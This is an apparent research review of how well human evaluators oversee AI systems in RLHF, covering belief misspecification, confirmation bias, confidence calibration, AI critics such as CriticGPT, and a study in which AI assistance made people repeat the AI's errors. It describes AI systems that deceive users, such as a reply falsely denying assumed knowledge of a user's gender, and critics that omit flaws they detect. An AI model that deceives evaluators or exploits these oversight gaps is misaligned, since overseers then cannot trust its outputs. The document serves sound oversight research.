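Even with sensible assumptions, developers will get some of an evaluator's beliefs slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan constructed cases in which a small bias missing from the model of the human makes the error in the inferred values arbitrarily large. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

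Suppose an evaluator assigns a penalty of 10 to a security vulnerability, and two blocks of code differ only in how likely she thinks each is to contain one. Developers infer the penalty by dividing the difference between her ratings by the difference between her probability estimates.

- If she thinks the chance is 90% for one block and zero for the other, her ratings differ by 9. Developers who wrongly put the 90% at 87% infer a cost of about 10.3, which is close enough for most purposes.
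- If she thinks the chance is 2% for one block and zero for the other, her ratings differ by 0.2. Developers who make an error of the same size, and think that she considers the second block riskier by one percentage point, conclude that she values each vulnerability at +20.

So a three-point error is almost harmless in one case but reverses her values in the other. The error does little harm when the evaluator has strong and clearly different beliefs about the outputs she is comparing. This is a reason to ask her about clear-cut cases, although the most important faults may be ones she hardly ever suspects.

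### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators' beliefs about how capable the system is can also affect their choices, even when they see everything that happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. An evaluator who overestimates the car will prefer the clip of it driving along the cliff, and training on that preference may produce a car that later drives off the cliff.

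They tested whether such beliefs change people's choices by randomly assigning online participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small by convention (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group would be more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

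The result depends on heavy filtering. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and analysed 46 per group, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked both video groups which skills the car still needed to learn, and used GPT-4 to score how safe the replies made the car sound. The crash group's replies scored lower, which suggests that the video changed beliefs about this particular car.

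Dandekar and colleagues also put a limit on the damage such a mistaken belief can do. The ideal belief, in their theory, is the one that would lead to the best policy training could produce from the available comparisons. Let δ be the largest gap between the evaluator's estimate of an action's long-run value and the estimate she would make with the ideal belief. Then

loss in average value ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

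where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the gap, and if γ is 0.99, it is at most a hundred times. A further result shows that mistakes about situations the system rarely meets cost proportionally less. The basic bound assumes that evaluators compare single actions without random error, and that the system can learn a separate response to each situation and obeys every preference. Language models don't work like that, because learning about one situation changes their behaviour in others.

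In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent slipped and how often a synthetic evaluator thought it did. Accurate beliefs were usually best. When the agent never slipped, an evaluator who knew this produced an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.49 for one who assumed it slipped 10% of the time. When the agent slipped half the time, an accurate evaluator produced −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one who assumed it never slipped. But when the agent slipped 10% of the time, assuming it never slipped produced 3.11 and the accurate belief only 1.47, so correcting an evaluator's belief doesn't always improve the result.

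Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them its current behaviour. This changes evaluators' beliefs instead of inferring them, so it avoids the ambiguity between beliefs and values. They warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate evaluators, for example by hiding failures, so they recommend showing a representative sample.

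### What can separate values from beliefs

The driving experiment also suggests a way to tell values and beliefs apart. Random assignment makes the groups' values similar on average, so a difference in their choices probably reflects what the videos led them to believe. Developers could run a similar test with the installation logs by telling some evaluators, truthfully, that half of the runs with clean logs had failed. An evaluator who values success should then lower her rating of a clean log from 0.9 to 0.5, while one who simply likes clean logs should not change it. The test works only if developers know the failure rate and evaluators believe them.

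When developers know the correct answer, they can test more directly whether a mistaken rating comes from a false belief or a preference. For example, if they know that an installation failed, they can ask the evaluator to rate its clean log, reveal the failure, and ask again. A drop to zero suggests the evaluator had a false belief, while a rating that stays at 0.9 suggests a preference for clean logs. Developers can run this test when they planted the fault themselves, when a program can test the result, or when an expert can check a sample. They can't run it on work that nobody knows how to check. What they learn from checkable cases applies to the rest only if the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistake there, and a system in training may find outputs that cause new kinds.

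Later outcomes can show what nobody knew when the evaluator gave her rating. A faulty installation will probably cause trouble once somebody tries to use it, and how a car drives after training shows whether evaluators overestimated it. But outcomes may arrive too late to correct the training, have several possible causes, or be disasters that developers can't allow even once. They also show only what was true, so developers need a record of what the evaluator believed at the time.

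The simplest way to get that record is to ask her, alongside each rating, how likely she thinks it is that the installation worked. Developers can ask this about almost any output, including work that nobody can check. The answer helps them interpret her rating, but it doesn't tell them whether the installation worked. They also have to assume that she answers honestly, since in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework her answer is just more behaviour to explain. The question also has to name the right feature, because someone who has never thought of a particular vulnerability will not mention it. Even then, a confused evaluator may have no definite belief to report. When developers can't get any of this information, they need protocols that tolerate mistakes without locating them.

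## Whether people can tell when their own judgement fails

If evaluators were less sure of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones, their doubts would be the easiest way to find their mistakes. Developers could ask for a confidence rating with each judgement, then get second opinions on the doubtful ones or leave them out of training. AISI's suggestion of giving more weight to confident verdicts depends on the same assumption, which researchers can test only on questions where somebody already knows the answer.

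### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether 100 outputs are acceptable, and each gets 75 right.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% on all 100 | 75 of 100 |
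| Beth | 90% on 50 outputs, 60% on the other 50 | 45 of the first 50, 30 of the rest |
| Carla | 99% on 50 outputs, 90% on the other 50 | 45 of the first 50, 30 of the rest |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help developers find her 25 mistakes. Whichever of her verdicts they throw away, they will lose about three right ones for every wrong one. Beth is just as well calibrated, and her confidence also discriminates between right and wrong verdicts. If developers keep only the verdicts she is 90% sure of, they lose half the data but reduce the error rate from 25% to 10%.

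Carla is badly overconfident, but developers can correct for that by comparing her ratings with known answers and then reading her 90% as 60%, which makes her as useful as Beth. They can't do the same for Anna, because rescaling can't separate verdicts that she rated identically.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Anna's AUC is 0.5, while Beth and Carla both have 0.7. If Beth's were 0.6, keeping the more confident half of her verdicts would reduce her error rate to 17.5% instead of 10%.

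### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find an AI system's mistakes when they have time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers.

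Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from an early version of GPT-4 and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a last estimate. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

Half of the participants also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the guidance included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the possible translations.

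After about 16 hours of research each, participants with guidance got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Deferring to the AI, meaning accepting its answers without testing them because they are usually right, would have scored 75% with no research.

These totals could hide some success, since participants might have caught several of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected as many of its correct answers. But their estimates show that, on average, they became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so it gave some indication of where the AI was mistaken.

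Lower confidence changes an evaluator's verdict only if it falls below 50%. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. The average shift in their estimates would take someone from 50% to about 82% when the AI's initial answer was right, and to about 69% when it was wrong. That person would accept the AI's answer in both cases.

Evaluators are sometimes right to become more confident after research. Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and her research finds a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. She should become about 83% sure if she finds no contradiction and drop to about 27% if she finds one. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 60%. If her research could never expose a wrong answer, her confidence should stay at 75%.

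Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits an existing belief. Many participants treated a lack of contradictions as support. One found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt 100% certain of the wrong answer. Another found a legal question too hard to understand and went with the AI because it was usually right. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, so some of the effect could come from questions on which online sources happen to be misleading.

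Participants with guidance moved towards the AI's wrong answers as much as those without it, but moved less towards its right answers, so the guidance created doubt only where the AI was correct. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 wrong answers thought just 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Offering money for accuracy didn't remove the bias either. The researchers ran the study in two waves and offered participants in the second a $15 bonus for most correct answers. In the first wave, participants with guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second this difference disappeared. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that confidence in wrong answers rose in the second wave too.

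The extended version also describes ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73% as well, but their scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled everyone's score towards the AI's, including the scores of people who would have done better alone. These results can't establish that, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

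Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the wider promise of scalable oversight, the search for methods that keep human judgement useful on work people can't judge unaided. They tested simple methods on two-option questions, with non-experts and weak guidance, and some participants may not have tried very hard. They think experts, or people judging easier material, might show less bias.

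People sometimes caught the AI's mistakes. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, the AI itself supported the right answer during the conversation. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a system whose false answers were consistent with each other.

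### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), seemed more encouraging. It found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

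Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed, as a simpler explanation for some of the improvement, that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions in a test and has to guess among four options on the others. Alone, she scores 47.5%. A model that is right 70% of the time, regardless of what she knows, scores 70%. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores 79%:

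0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

She beats the model by nine points without evaluating any of its answers. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy scores 98.6%, so her advantage shrinks to 0.6 points. In both cases, she accepts every mistake the model makes on questions she can't answer herself.

This strategy requires self-knowledge, because she has to recognise which answers she knows. But overseeing a more capable system requires recognising when the system is wrong about a question she couldn't have answered.

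Bowman and colleagues' study used two sets of questions. On the first, a broad test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. We would expect this if participants answered easily when they knew the answer and struggled when they didn't. Hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, so these results don't show that talking to the model did any harm.

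The questions in the second set were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Here the length of the conversation made no significant difference, but people working with the model still beat the model alone. They could hardly have known the answers beforehand, so the simple strategy doesn't explain why they did better.

Recchia and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment is a partial test of their explanation, because they chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Participants scored 55% before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, while the AI alone scored 75%. With little knowledge of their own to add, they did slightly worse than if they had always deferred to the AI.

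### Judging an answer by its explanation

Most evaluators don't have 20 minutes for each output and have to rely on how an answer reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge answers that way. Participants read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

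When people read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

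Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were much less confident when a model expressed doubt.

This suggests making a model's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match, and both calibration and discrimination improved. The remedy depends on the model having well-founded doubts and expressing them honestly, so it would not help with mistakes the model is sure about.

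Recognising a doubtful answer is also easier than correcting it. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. The model was right on about half of all the questions, so people tended to overrule it where it was weaker than usual, but they would have been right more often if they had kept its answers.

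### Misjudging one's own work

The participants in these experiments were mostly judging subjects they knew little about. But a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that software developers badly misjudged how AI tools affected their speed even on their own projects, where they should have been better judges.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI tools affected the speed of 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI tools were allowed. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

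The researchers calculated the slowdown from the developers' own reports of how long each task took, so the developers could generally keep track of time. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

Developers get different feedback on these two judgements. A developer finds out how long every task takes, so she can learn which kinds are slow, but she never finds out how long the same task would have taken without AI. She has to imagine that, and other impressions may influence her answer. For example, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

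The slowdown itself may not apply to other developers or newer tools. Becker and colleagues stress that these developers knew their large, complex projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. In a second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or slowed the developers slightly.

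METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence for how large. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most. It can't show whether developers have become better at judging the effect, because many of those who expected the most from AI never tested that expectation.

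Surveys don't solve this problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Their answers to different questions were mostly consistent. But a worker who overestimates AI's benefits can do so in every answer, and METR points out that consistency can't show whether respondents' perceptions are accurate.

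METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to correct their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also help less with the work they do.

People can misjudge how much they use AI. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, they said 20% and the actual rate was 38%, although using AI brought no measurable savings in time or effort. In a study described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, but did not recognise the decline.

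### Why confidence can be misleading

Psychologists documented similar errors long before language models existed. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

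The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities. People trying to recall a capital quickly notice if nothing comes to mind. But they seldom have to explain how a lock works, so they seldom discover that they can't. They can also think they understand something because they can see it in front of them.

Something similar may happen when an evaluator reads a clear explanation from an AI system. She can follow each sentence without testing whether she could have spotted a mistake. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) similarly argues that students give AI tutors high ratings for smooth, immediate answers because fluency feels like understanding. Developers could ask evaluators to explain an output in their own words before rating it. That should expose some confusion, but it would help less with false beliefs, which people can often explain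 fluently.

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) proposed that people who lack a skill can also be unable to tell that they lack it. Kruger and Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour and asked them to estimate how they compared with others. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one.

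Critics replied that much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. If everyone, regardless of skill, guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 52 points on average and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. The results would look like Kruger and Dunning's even though weak performers had no less insight than strong ones. Luck adds to the effect, because people with the lowest scores are more likely to have been unlucky. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, attributed the findings to this kind of regression to the mean and people's general tendency to consider themselves above average.

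Kruger and Dunning also found support for their explanation in an experiment where a short course in logic helped weak performers recognise how badly they had done on a test they had already taken. But even if the critics are right, developers can't rely on evaluators to report their own competence, because self-ratings contain no information about who is good at the task when everyone guesses the 65th percentile.

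### Learning when to doubt oneself

Some people do develop reliable judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) brought together Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying the intuitive skill of experts such as firefighters. They largely agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust if their environment contains regular cues to what will happen and they have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the test results arrive. Long-range political forecasters get neither regular cues nor rapid feedback, but they can feel just as certain. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

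People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

The same condition helps explain the illusion of explanatory depth and the developers' mixed results. People judge themselves better when clear outcomes regularly correct them, such as when they try to recall a capital city or finish a task they expected to be quick. They do worse when they never have to explain what they think they understand, or can't see what would have happened without AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also lists a lack of feedback as one reason people evaluate themselves superficially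 when they use AI.

An evaluator who compares two answers for RLHF usually submits her choice and moves on to the next pair without finding out whether she was right. Practice can make her faster and more consistent, but she can't learn from it which of her judgements to doubt.

Developers can give evaluators some of the feedback they lack by mixing in outputs of known quality and telling evaluators how well they judged them. An evaluator may then learn that she tends to miss a certain kind of error, or that long explanations make her too confident. These lessons help with other work only if she makes the same mistakes there.

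On fuzzy tasks, such as judging a research plan that nobody can yet check, an evaluator's only quick feedback may be other people's opinions. Developers can tell her how often she agrees with her colleagues, but that teaches her to predict their verdicts. If they share her false belief, their agreement will make her more confident in it.

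## Whether AI assistance helps people catch errors

An evaluator who can't find a mistake on her own may still recognise it when someone points it out. She might read a long program twice without noticing that it fails on an empty list, but agree within seconds once a comment marks the line. This is the main hope behind AI assistance, in which a second model, called a critic, looks for flaws and the person only has to confirm them.

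Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, state that using AI critics to assist evaluators assumes that judging a critic's help is easier than judging the original output. They compare this to the idea in computer science that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. If the assumption holds, people can train a critic even for tasks they can't reliably judge unaided. A critic as capable as the system it examines might also keep up with that system as both improve.

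### Flaws that evaluators could confirm

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a model help people find faults in summaries. Evaluators received a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and listed as many faults in the summary as they could. Some of them also saw eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. Evaluators without critiques found fault with 54% of the model's summaries, and those with critiques found fault with 78%.

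Evaluators might have been accepting false criticisms from the model, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help, compared with 27% without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. So the model helped people find more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of invalid critiques. But assisted evaluators still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and the largest increase was in minor flaws.

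A model's critique can also omit a flaw that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed summaries from good ones with how well the models could describe the flaws. They concluded that the models encoded relevant information that did not appear in their critiques, and found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. An evaluator who reads only the critique could therefore feel reassured about a summary that the model would classify as flawed.

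Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF on these rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew about the inserted bugs, they knew what a good critique should find. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

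CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering.

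McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a human rater had marked as flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially only 6% of the time.

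These figures suggest that human raters had passed many faulty answers, but they don't measure how much the critique improved anyone's judgement. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so some of the difference may be because those answers were worse to begin with. Also, only the contractors judged whether the complaints were justified, and someone who has just read a confident complaint may agree with it too readily.

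CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced more complete critiques and more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

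When an AI critic invents a bug, an evaluator who can check the claim only loses time, but one who can't may come away with a false belief about the code. If many evaluators use the same critic, they may all make the same mistake, turning what could have been random error into systematic error. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases like this and make RLHF worse. Because the comparison would have been expensive, they did not train a system on critic-assisted ratings. Their results therefore show that people wrote better reviews, but not whether those reviews would lead to a better system.

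### People and AI make different mistakes

These experiments mainly counted the faults people found. Oversight also depends on what people do when the AI's verdict is wrong, since human evaluators are there to correct those errors.

Shi and colleagues measured whether AI assistance helps people catch errors, using 3,957 items from eight datasets and 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The raters answered factual questions and reasoning puzzles, chose between two replies to a user, decided whether a household robot should refuse a task, and looked for deception or sabotage in records of AI behaviour. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI would leave people little to correct. The results therefore describe tasks that were hard for AI rather than a typical sample of its work.

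At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict. Committees without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They made some of their mistakes on different items. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who could always pick the correct verdict when either was correct would score

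65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model would have left less room for improvement than pairing it with people. On the held-out test items, perfect selection between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9%, compared with 79.1% between Sonnet and people and 78.1% between Gemini and people. The human committees were slightly less accurate than either model, but their errors overlapped less with the models' errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other.

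### How assistance reduced corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help, candidate answers and subtasks. For candidate answers, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. Raters saw them in random order, without seeing which one Sonnet considered most likely. For subtasks, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and combined the results for the rater to review.

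On items that Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers reduced the committees' accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. On items that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with subtasks. On items that the models got right, the committees' accuracy was 7.3 points higher with candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with subtasks.

The following table converts these percentages into results per 1,000 items.

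| Per 1,000 items | No help, compared with Sonnet | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, AI wrong | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| Committee right, AI right | 498 | 546 | 493 | 565 |
| Committee right in total | 625 | 617 | 625 | 645 |
| Right with perfect selection | 780 | 724 | 766 | 714 |

Candidate answers made little difference to the committees' total score, and subtasks raised it. But with either kind of help, committees corrected at least 39% fewer of the AI's errors, and the best score people and AI could reach together fell by more than five points.

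The total hides this because it is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = share of items AI gets right × accuracy on those items + share AI gets wrong × accuracy on those items

The models were right on nearly two thirds of the items, so a modest gain in people's accuracy on those items could make up for a large loss on the rest. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about fact-checking research at Google DeepMind, had already warned that an assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate than they would be alone on the items it gets wrong.

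Average accuracy is even less informative when the AI is more accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of items. Without its help, a committee is right on 80% of the items the AI gets right and 40% of the items it gets wrong, or 78% overall. With its help, the committee is right on 97% and 10%, or about 93% overall. The committee's accuracy rises by about 15 points, but the committee catches 5 of the AI's errors per 1,000 items instead of 20.

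Shi and colleagues also measure how far the two sets of errors coincide:

share of items corrected = P(committee right) × P(AI wrong) − excess overlap

If the committees' errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, committees without help would have corrected about 217 errors per 1,000 items. They corrected 127, a shortfall of 90. When committees were given candidate answers, the shortfall grew to about 143. With Gemini, giving committees subtasks increased it from about 97 to 156. Evaluators with help repeated the AI's mistakes more often, so their approval was weaker evidence that the AI was right.

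The effect also appeared in decisions about safety. On one set of detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, as evaluators became more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

Both methods improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that required searching. The assistants could not search the web on these factual questions, although the AI used for comparison could.

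These comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the differences. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small. For example, only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks.

Differences in data processing can also look like effects of assistance. On the cultural questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people without help because they were typed in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the ratings from people with subtasks, whose interface restricted what they could type. Before the researchers corrected the problem, it accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset.

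Still, under both methods, the groups with help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if people were following the AI. If those groups had simply contained weaker raters, we would expect them to do worse on both kinds of item.

### When the right answer is already on the screen

The optimistic argument assumes that people will recognise a correct criticism when they see it. Showing raters a list of candidate answers tested a similar assumption, because the list sometimes contained the right answer when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% of the time when choosing between replies. They never saw Sonnet's ranking, so they couldn't have been following it. Perhaps the arguments for the wrong answers were more persuasive, or the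 features that misled Sonnet also misled the raters.

In one conversation, a user asked an AI system which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the system's answer assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the system replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without AI help recognised this reply as deceptive. Sonnet offered the correct reading, that the earlier answer had implied a gender, but favoured the reading that the reply was literally true. Two of the three raters who saw both readings chose the wrong one.

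A bug is often easier to confirm than a deceptive message, because a programmer can run the code and watch it fail. No such test exists for deception. The evaluator has to interpret the message, and an argument for the wrong interpretation can sound at least as good as an argument for the right one. How much easier it is to confirm an error than to find one therefore depends on the task, and the difference may be smallest on fuzzy tasks.

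The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts for people to answer, but Gemini often answered everything. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left the rater no unanswered question in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing the model's work.

The choice of subtasks could also steer the rater. In one case, raters had to predict which of two replies a user had preferred. The user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The first reply engaged with that worry, while the second began with general reassurance. Gemini asked which reply gave the more "empathetic and detailed validation" and filled in the second as the answer. All three raters with subtasks chose the second reply, while all three without help had correctly chosen the first. Shi and colleagues selected such cases for their large effects, so the cases can't be used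 to estimate how often assistance misleads people.

### Knowing when to prefer the human

Developers could avoid some of this damage by letting people judge without AI help and then choosing between their judgments and the AI's. To gain anything, they would need to recognise the items on which people are right and the AI is wrong.

Shi and colleagues tried to identify these items using the people's and models' confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human–AI pairing, with several selection rules. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than if they had used the better source, human or AI, for every item. They achieved almost none of the potential gain of more than ten points.

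One reason is that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The AUC, which is 0.5 at chance, was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the level of agreement within human committees. Rescaling improved calibration but did not consistently improve this separation.

Even if an AI's doubts are accurate, they may not be a good reason to prefer people's answers, because an item that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for people. The researchers sampled five answers from Sonnet for each item and looked at cases where no more than three agreed. On the cultural questions, people alone were right in 33 of these cases and Sonnet alone in 17, so Sonnet's uncertainty was a good reason to prefer people. It was a bad reason on the reasoning puzzles, where people alone were right in 11 cases and Sonnet alone in 17.

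The AI can also be consistently wrong. On the unsafe robot tasks, one selection rule missed 39 human corrections to Sonnet's verdicts because Sonnet had given the same answer all five times in each case. If developers consult people only when the AI seems unsure, nobody will review these errors.

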